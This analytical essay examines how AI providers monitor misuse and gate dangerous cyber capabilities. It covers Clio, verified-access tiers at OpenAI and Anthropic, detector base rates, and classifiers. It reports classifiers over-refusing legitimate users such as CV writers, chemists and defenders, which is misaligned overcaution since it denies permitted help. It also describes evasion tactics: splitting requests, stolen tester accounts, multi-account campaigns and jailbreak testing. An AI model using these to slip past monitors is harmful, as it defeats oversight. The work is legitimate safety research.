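There is less evidence that monitoring uncovers entirely new kinds of misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It had tested the model beforehand but recognised that it couldn't anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations. Staff used the results to refine safeguards and to act against some accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues don't describe what those accounts had done. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unknown risks in political conversations, and most of what it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules already banned. The published cases mostly show Anthropic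 finding known kinds of abuse that it would otherwise have missed, which is useful but less than proponents of open access claim.

People make the final decisions. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read the conversations Anthropic has flagged as possible violations. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban the accounts in a Clio cluster, since some may belong to innocent users. It also says it generally doesn't remove an account for a single instance of sexually explicit content, and that it removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated.

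Anthropic also uses the results to improve its other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's ratings of how worrying each cluster was with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it, and looked for classifier errors where the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. The CVs were possibly flagged because they contain so much personal information. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Correcting the false flags helps legitimate users too, because the provider can stop blocking them.

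#### How well it worked in tests

Anthropic's staff first checked Clio by hand, reading 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left some out. The staff also rated how harmful each conversation was, and their rankings agreed closely with the model's, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments to clusters, on average 3 per cent of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there.

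Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole process on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects partly explains the drop, and that some of the categories overlapped.

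The lower figure is more relevant to misuse, but even it may overstate Clio's performance. Claude models both wrote the conversations and sorted them, and none of the artificial users were trying to deceive a monitor. The tests also measured only whether Clio could sort conversations by subject. Measuring what proportion of real misusers it finds would require a list of all of them.

Clio has two limitations that weaken the case for open access. It can't establish a user's intent if the user misrepresents it or splits a task across several models. It also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The argument for restricting access first is strongest for that kind of misuse, and a provider with open access would have to rely on other tools to address it, such as its blocking classifiers.

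### Optimistic security

Povey considered what an organisation needs before it can let people act first and check afterwards, an approach he called "optimistic security" in the title of another 1999 paper. In his example, an employee comes to work early to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The rules forbid her to edit them and the administrator isn't there, so she will miss the deadline if she follows the rules.

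Povey divided user actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid outright; and questionable ones, which may be legitimate but need more privileges than the user normally has. Conventional access control permits only legitimate actions. An optimistic system also permits questionable actions, but records them. An administrator later decides whether each one was reasonable. If it wasn't, the administrator can repair the damage and then warn the user, punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

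This depends on three assumptions. Users must generally be trustworthy, they must need questionable actions only occasionally, and the administrator must be able to recover from any damage. Povey then set out rules for the system itself, which amount to the following:

- The administrator can check whether the data is in a valid state.
- Every permitted action has a certified way to reverse it or compensate for it, and the system refuses to run any action that lacks one.
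- The system authenticates each user and allows only the actions for which that user has authorisation.
- The system writes each action to a log that users can add to but not change, with enough detail to reconstruct the action and reverse it.
- Only an administrator can authorise users.

These conditions are stricter than the word "optimistic" suggests, and an AI provider with open sign-up would struggle to meet them. Most of its users are probably trustworthy, but dual-use requests arrive constantly, so its reviewers have far more to examine than an administrator who checks an occasional printer change. Povey's administrator could also find and punish users, whereas a stranger whose account an AI provider has closed may open another. To meet the authentication rule in any useful sense, the provider would have to restore some of the identity checks that open access was supposed to remove.

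The rule about reversal is the hardest. Povey built a prototype called tudo, which saved copies of files before a user changed them so that an administrator could restore them. But if a user had loosened the protection on the password file, the administrator could restore it and still not know what the user had done in the meantime. Povey also left open how to reverse network communications, because it wasn't clear what would compensate for them. A chatbot's answer is one such communication, although a customer may be able to restore files that an AI agent has edited.

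Povey thought optimistic security was unsuitable for financial systems, where the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits, but possibly right for health care, where people work together under time pressure and it may be better to fix problems afterwards. He expected most organisations to combine it with access restriction. After building tudo, a system that relaxed the principle of least privilege, he had more respect for that principle.

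Others have been less cautious. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, from a talk at an event organised by Cornell University, says that access control "doesn't work", that 40 years of experience prove this, and that its basic problem is that its job is to refuse access. It proposes concentrating on things that actually happened instead of the many things that might. Schneier offered Wikipedia as the ultimate example of open access with auditing. Wikipedia fits Povey's conditions well because an editor can undo vandalism by restoring the previous version of a page. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that nobody can undo a data leak this way, and that Wikipedia had restricted who could edit some articles.

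A later version of the idea suits AI providers better. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) separate core prohibitions, which prevent disaster, from ancillary ones, which make it harder for an attacker to cause one. The system always enforces the core prohibitions, but it enforces the ancillary ones only past a threshold that depends partly on the user's history and trust level. A provider could apply this by blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone and answering ordinary security questions freely until an account's behaviour gave it a reason to stop. But it would need classifiers that reliably recognised the most dangerous requests as they arrived, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for lack of such safeguards.

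## The case for access on condition of being monitored

Proponents of conditional access want the provider to grant a dangerous capability only to people it has verified, and only if they agree that it may examine how they use it. Monitoring often can't show why someone is making a request. Verification helps by establishing facts that the text of the request can't, for example that the person asking works for a penetration-testing firm. It can't show what she does once she has access, so the provider uses monitoring to check whether she does the work she described in her application.

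Most users would notice little difference, because they could make ordinary requests without applying for access. Only people who want capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else would have to agree to be monitored.

### Matching the answer to the person

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a safety system that judges only the text of a request will refuse some virologists or help some people who want to make a weapon, however strict it is. Some systems consider who is asking and why, but they infer this from what the user writes, which an attacker can make up. An attacker can also split a request into parts. A model that won't explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection may still identify which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and enough answers of that kind could together provide the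 information it refused to give.

Wybitul proposes a check in three steps:

1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. A classifier sorts the model's output into these categories.
3. If the output falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user holds the right verification, and stops the answer if not.

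The first version would have only two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require a work email address and confirmation from the user's institution, which an outside identity-checking company would handle. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

The response also depends on how confident the classifier is. If it is confident that an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses unverified users and tells them which verification is missing. If the case is borderline, the user gets the answer, but the system logs it in more detail so that reviewers can later check the classifier's judgment. Verified users get their answers without interruption, while the system keeps a log so that auditors can check how they use their access.

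Sorting answers instead of questions helps catch requests split into innocent-looking questions, because each answer is still about virology. But a category broad enough to include the antibody question would also stop many biology students. Wybitul accepts that false positives will cause friction and that the scheme raises problems of privacy and unequal access.

The classifier is also a technical weak point. A separate program has to be fast enough not to delay the answer, and a small, fast program may miss what a more capable model is writing. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model with gradient routing, a training method that confines what the model learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of it. Virology examples would train only a small "expert" module, which the model would learn to switch on when it needed that knowledge, and switching it on would trigger the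 credential check. Wybitul describes this design as theoretical and still in need of testing in large models, but the rest of the scheme could run on ordinary classifiers.

The scheme can do less than the paper's title suggests. Wybitul uses a credential, which shows who someone is, as a proxy for what that person intends. A virologist who wanted to do harm would have the right credential and could be caught only through the background log. Wybitul doesn't explain who would read the log or what would prompt them to look.

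### One vulnerability at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 flags the chat or declines, and may offer something safer, such as a program that checks for affected versions. If the user is a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes a deliberately vulnerable server and code that attacks it, and runs both.

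The user then asks the model to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender, but offers to help her check systems she owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, writes a tool to attack the live target and tests it by breaking into the demonstration server.

OpenAI chose these examples to promote its programme, but they show clearly what verification adds. The first request is worded the same in both cases, and only the account differs. The second request is harder to judge because nothing in it shows who owns the website. OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps establish who the user is, and a log can show the target. The provider still has to rely on the tester's word that the work is authorised,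 or get evidence from the website's owner.

### Closer monitoring in return for more capability

Differential access is a strategy for distributing advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Its proponents would let everyone use the low-risk capabilities, give riskier ones to verified defenders, and keep the most dangerous for a select few. A defender could ask for a restricted capability for a particular job, and the developer could grant it on condition of closer monitoring. For example, an independent researcher might be allowed to generate working attacks if she agrees to detailed activity logs and stronger login security. The logs also protect her, since they can reveal that someone has stolen her account.

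Monitoring lets a developer give access to people it would otherwise refuse. A developer that refuses all cybersecurity defenders may leave them worse off than attackers who have stolen a similar model or built their own. But skilled defenders may also have the best reasons to refuse monitoring, because their requests can contain a client's unrepaired security flaws, details of its network, and personal data that they have a legal duty to protect. Society may be better off if they use the model under monitoring, even though their clients would prefer that they didn't use it at all.

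Some of the monitoring is less intrusive. The timing and volume of requests, together with login records, can help reveal a stolen account without anyone reading a client's code. But checking whether a tester is keeping to her stated purpose usually requires reading the content. Competition makes it harder for a developer to insist on such monitoring, because a rival could attract customers by recording less.

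### OpenAI's case against a closed list

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify themselves by submitting a photo of a government ID, which Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI monitored unverified users too. According to its developer page *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older, less capable model.

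On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On this view, risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model, so a provider should set objective criteria, such as identity checks, automate them where it can, and admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

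The argument is strongest for small defenders. A regional hospital or a volunteer software maintainer is unlikely to become an AI company's launch partner, but attackers may still target them. There is some evidence that OpenAI applied its rules evenly. *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

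In the same post, OpenAI also announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model, but initially offered it only to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The criteria for Daybreak, as the programme was later named, include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which an identity check can't establish. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was reporting that selective access had given AI companies a new kind of power to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Published rules make that power more predictable, but the provider still writes the rules and decides who meets them.

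In August, OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue access removed filters around the model, but the model still refused almost every request in the test, so the important decision for this kind of work is who gets Red access. This was OpenAI's own test, and it measured only whether the models complied.

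Red access also shows how much can depend on trust in the user. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft by approved users. In August, it presented as a success that GPT-5.6-Cyber had complied with a request to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A tester could use the tool to show a client how exposed its machines are, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts. A provider willing to supply such code depends much more on choosing the right users and noticing when one of them misuses it.

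### How the two programmes compare

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started with a single level of access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it planned to expand the program, and in October it introduced three tiers. All three include recent Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, but by October individual researchers could apply for access to its successors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become much more alike since OpenAI argued against a closed list.

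The table shows the tiers as OpenAI and Anthropic described them at the end of November and the beginning of December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking repairs | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits and vulnerability research | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
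| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic, background checks |
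| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems, such as power grids | Red Team conditions plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

Anthropic gives more detail about the evidence it wants. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skills. An established penetration-testing firm can qualify with one recognised proof, such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access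 with the US government.

Requiring advance approval only partly answers the question that OpenAI's live-website example left open. Anthropic learns that the team has a procedure for getting permission, but still has to trust the team to follow it.

Both companies forbid some uses at every tier. Anthropic's list includes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, and any request with stated malicious intent. An attacker can get around the rule on malicious intent by not stating theirs. Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place for approved users. OpenAI forbids testing systems without the owner's permission and keeps some safeguards on even under Red.

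Approval normally covers an organisation's internal work. Security firms that want to use Anthropic's programme for clients need a separate approval for each service. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model. By December it was also considering defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI has a separate route for partners, who can use its cyber models in security products and managed services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

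Monitoring is an explicit condition of Anthropic's programme. Members must let the company retain data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. By default the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls for Daybreak, along with identity checks, account security, limits on approved use and legal attestations.

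The programmes differ most in what they publish about losing access. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and that serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope, but its help pages don't describe a comparable procedure for removing them from Daybreak. OpenAI did tell existing individual members that they needed a physical key and the other account protections by 1 October to keep their access.

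Both companies have kept adjusting the conditions. OpenAI now requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, even for organisations that already have Red. By 30 November it had loosened one rule, so a Blue user in a Red-approved organisation could get fewer refusals from the flagship GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived API keys.

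### Whether combining the controls combines their costs

Critics can object that users get the disadvantages of both controls. They have to apply, show a passport, buy a security key and wait for an answer, and the provider still records their work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. Combining the controls also creates a privacy risk, because a file linking a named tester to unfixed flaws in clients' systems would be worth more to a thief than either the tester's passport or an anonymous log.

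Some legitimate defenders can't meet the conditions. A two-person firm may not have company-controlled devices or run background checks. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and considers whether a government could compel an applicant to share its access. Each condition may be reasonable, but together they favour large companies with compliance departments.

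Supporters reply that these burdens fall on relatively few people, who get fewer refusals in return. Anthropic says developers don't need the programme to review their own code or repair known flaws. Without it, specialists are often refused, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. A tester who loses a day's work to refusals may prefer to wait two weeks and then be interrupted less often.

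Each control can also reduce the work the other requires. If a provider limits a dangerous capability to the 200 of its 10,000 users who need it, its reviewers can concentrate on those 200 when they look for misuse of it. They can also compare each user's requests with what she said she would do. An account registered to a team that analyses malware should attract attention if it starts attacking a bank's website.

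Using both controls can also stop more attackers. Suppose ten attackers want the capability, and verification alone would stop eight while monitoring alone would stop five in time. If the two controls fail independently, together they would stop nine. These numbers are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures in its programme descriptions for how many approved users it has caught misusing their access.

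The assumption that the two controls fail independently is also doubtful. An attacker who steals a penetration tester's account bypasses verification, and monitoring is less likely to flag the attacker's requests because the account's normal traffic consists of attempts to break into other people's systems.

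## Whether misuse can be recognised in the traffic

Most misuse is easier to recognise than an attack from a penetration tester's stolen account, and a provider can build a detector that catches much of it. But if misusers are rare enough, the detector will still flag far more honest users than misusers, and every flag either takes a reviewer's time or hinders an honest user.

### The base-rate problem

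The base rate is the share of all users or requests that are misuse. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why it matters with the example of a medical test. The test is correct for 99 per cent of ill people and 99 per cent of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber ill people who do by about a hundred to one.

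The same calculation works for a misuse detector:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b \times d}{b \times d + (1-b) \times f}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate (the share of misuse that the detector flags) and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate use that it flags). When *b* is tiny, false flags far outnumber true ones, so lowering *f* helps much more than raising *d*.

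Axelsson applied this to an imaginary computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught both intrusions could wrongly flag only one event in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Citing research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. In published tests of intrusion detectors, he found that several raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often, although a few came close to his standard. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, says that the problem remains and that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

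In an illustration with invented figures, 100 of an AI provider's 1,000,000 users misuse the system. A detector flags 95 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would lose about 105 honest users for each misuser it removed.

A second check on only the flagged users can make the flags much more accurate. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true flags but only 0.1 per cent of the false ones. About 86 misusers and 10 honest users remain flagged, so roughly nine flags in ten are right. But the provider misses nine or ten more misusers, in addition to the five that the first check missed.

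This result depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. A toxicology lecturer whose questions are wrongly flagged by the first check may be flagged by the second for the same reason. If the second check kept 10 per cent of the false flags instead of 0.1 per cent, about 1,000 honest users would still be flagged, and only 8 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Restricting access also reduces the work of monitoring. If the provider admits only 10,000 people, the first check wrongly flags about 100 of them instead of 9,999, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. But restricting access doesn't always make a flag more reliable. If all 100 misusers get through the vetting, about half the flags are right. If the vetting admits only one misuser, the base rate is back to one in 10,000 and nearly all the flags are wrong again.

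| Illustrative case | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1,000,000 users, 100 misusers | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 86 | 10 | 90% |
| Two checks with overlapping errors | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| One check, 10,000 users, 100 misusers | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| One check, 10,000 users, 1 misuser | 1 | 100 | 0.9% |

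A provider then has to decide what to do with flags that are probably wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A provider can instead respond mildly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A few extra refusals harm an honest user much less than losing their account would, so this response can make sense even when most flags are wrong. It is hardest on honest specialists, who make the most dual-use requests.

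### When honest and harmful requests are identical

The calculation so far assumes that a careful second review can establish whether a flag is correct. That may be impossible for dual-use requests. If a hospital's security officer and a ransomware gang ask for the weaknesses in the same code in the same words, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the text to tell them apart.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview allowed for different degrees of ambiguity. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report on the model, lists three categories that its classifiers looked for:

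- Prohibited use has almost no innocent purpose, such as developing a computer worm.
- High-risk dual use has some innocent purposes but could cause serious harm, such as developing exploits.
- Dual use is often innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

A classifier can do well on the first category using the text alone. In the other two, it can identify the subject of a request but often not the purpose. Anthropic didn't use these flags to block anything, because only vetted partners had access.

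Some mistakes that look like dual-use ambiguity happen because the classifier isn't good enough at the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system for blocking help with dangerous weapons. The system wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder test. If real traffic showed the same pattern, research chemists would have their questions wrongly flagged far more often than school pupils would.

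Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while blocking attacks equally well. Anthropic concluded that the problem was mainly a lack of capability, which bigger classifiers could fix. That is plausible for exam questions, since answering them is harmless whoever asks. But a bigger classifier may not be able to resolve the case of the security officer and the ransomware gang, because the answer that helps the officer would be dangerous in the gang's hands.

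### How often providers' classifiers err

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the newest published figures, and describes Anthropic's later system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system first runs a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and takes as input the numbers the main model computes internally while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model classifies the request and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

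Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in what it calls a shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flags were right. But because the system flagged only 0.05 per cent of all queries, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.05 per cent of honest ones, which is a twentieth of the false-positive rate in the illustration.

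But Anthropic counts queries, not users as in the illustration. If the flags fell at random, about 5 per cent of users who send 100 queries in a month would be flagged at least once. In practice the flags probably fall mostly on chemists and biologists, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them repeatedly.

The improvement over earlier versions is also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for the system described in 2025. In their comparison table, however, the last-generation system refuses 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and two intermediate designs refuse 0.038 and 0.036 per cent. On those figures, the final system refuses slightly more than those two designs. Its main advantages are that it uses about an eighth as much compute as the less demanding of the two and that testers found fewer serious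 weaknesses in it.

Those testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the system. They found one high-risk weakness, meaning a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No strategy worked on all eight, although experts outside the paid testing programme had found one that did against the previous version, using a lot of effort and automated tools. These results are good evidence that the system is difficult to defeat. But they measure successful strategies per attempt by people trying to win a reward, so they provide little evidence of what share of real misusers the system would catch.

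The study also offers evidence on whether two checks can make independent mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. A provider therefore seems to gain more from a second check that uses a different kind of evidence than from another classifier applied to the same text. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this agreement on attacks, while the illustration depends on the checks making different mistakes about honest users. The probe's mistakes about scientists matter because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

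OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra gives no error rates for its classifiers. It says that the model refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor, but doesn't say how often.

### Linking one user's requests over time

To catch harmful work spread over many requests, a provider has to examine related requests together, so it must store them for as long as it wants to compare them.

Linking requests over time can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the detector in the illustration checks every user each week, and the provider investigates only those flagged two weeks in a row. If the detector's mistakes are independent from week to week, this rule still catches 90 of the 100 misusers but flags only about 100 honest users, so nearly half the flags are right. However, some mistakes are likely to repeat, because honest users such as the toxicology lecturer send similar requests every week.

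*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) analyses each user's activity one session at a time, because misuse often forms a recognisable pattern over time. For example, refusals may pile up, or requests may arrive at the regular intervals typical of a bot. A single request is too short to show such a pattern, while an account's entire history can hide when an attack began.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025) measured how much a user's history helps detect misuse. They built harmful prompts from biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, and harmless ones from questions that such models answer. The harmful prompts did not have to look harmful individually. The detector kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history of 10 to 400 and evaluated them together.

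A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Adding the user's history raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small model trained for the task, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model, which seems to have been better at detecting what the prompts had in common. A detector that scores 0.86 would still rank the harmless case higher about one time in seven. The false-positive rate also rose significantly for every classifier when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

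*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses the history differently. Experts first list the components someone would need for a particular kind of harm. A language model then reads the AI system's outputs in each session and records which components they supplied. The detector counts the distinct components each user has received across sessions and flags users who have collected enough of the list. It uses outputs rather than requests because users can easily give an innocent reason for asking.

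Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using real ChatGPT conversations and artificial attacks. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent of the attacks. One that picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together caught 72.0 per cent, and the third, Magnet, caught 75.0 per cent. Looking across sessions clearly helped, although the difference between the last two detectors is small for a test of this size.

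A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are. When the session-by-session detector raised a flag, it was right 96.2 per cent of the time, and Magnet's other scores imply that its flags were right about 95 per cent of the time. Both figures come from a balanced test set, in which attacks were common. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Among the illustration's million users, almost all of them innocent, that rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms and 75 true ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be right.

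Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to an attacker's history made little difference to the detectors' overall scores. That is encouraging, but a history full of legitimate specialist work would be a harder test. Magnet never removes a component from a user's list, so an honest security consultant could collect enough over a year to be flagged. The method also finds only the kinds of harm that experts have broken down into components in advance. Isak and Dressman tested it on only two, phishing and incendiary devices, and assumed that each attacker used a single account.

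### Linking requests across accounts

Some attackers use many accounts, including fraudulent ones. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, can find this pattern in a large batch of past conversations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that finds similar patterns as requests arrive (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

The monitor works in four steps:

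1. An ordinary classifier gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The monitor compares the request with summaries of existing groups of similar requests from all accounts, and adds it to the closest group or starts a new one. Comparing it with every past request would be too slow.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests from elsewhere, the monitor collects the most suspicious examples.
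4. A language model reads these examples together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by mixing attacks spread over several accounts into records of ordinary coding and web tasks. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught between 81.1 and 87.2 per cent of campaigns and refused a request in 2.35 to 3.09 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75.0 per cent of campaigns and refused a request in 2.72 per cent of harmless conversations.

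Both monitors did worse when there were 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent, linking accounts raised the share of campaigns caught from 55 to 65.8 per cent. The linked monitor had to interrupt 4.30 per cent of harmless conversations to catch 85.0 per cent of campaigns, compared with 9.01 per cent for the standard monitor.

Linking accounts therefore catches more campaigns for the same number of false alarms, but there are still many. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. That rate is also about 30 times the share of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged, although the two systems cover different subjects and the first figure is a share of conversations, not queries. Misuse was still a hundred times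 more common in this test than among the users in the illustration.

The test was also easier than real traffic because the monitor mostly had to separate hacking from ordinary programming. The harmful tasks came from hacking exercises, while the harmless conversations were everyday coding and web tasks. Brown and colleagues treated the exercises as forbidden so that they had something realistic to detect, and they don't claim that providers should refuse them. A provider with many security customers would have to distinguish malicious hacking from legitimate security work.

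Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attempt under different accounts. The exercise also exposed many false positives affecting honest users. Ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory for too long, so other people's requests could make a new one look worse. To reduce these false positives, Brown and colleagues changed how the monitor selected its evidence. They say the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at hiding can still get part of a task done.

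### What would settle the question

Anthropic's figure of 0.05 per cent comes from real traffic but doesn't separate correct flags from incorrect ones. The academic studies do, but they use traffic that researchers assembled. To settle how well monitoring recognises misuse, someone would need to measure both the detection rate and the false-positive rate on a provider's real traffic, and an outside party would need to check the results.

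The false-positive rate is the easier of the two to measure. An outside auditor could investigate a random sample of flagged users. In the illustration, about nine of 1,000 sampled users flagged by the first check would be misusers, so the audit would show that nearly all the flags are wrong. For dual-use requests, the auditor would need evidence beyond the text, such as a client's confirmation that it had hired the tester.

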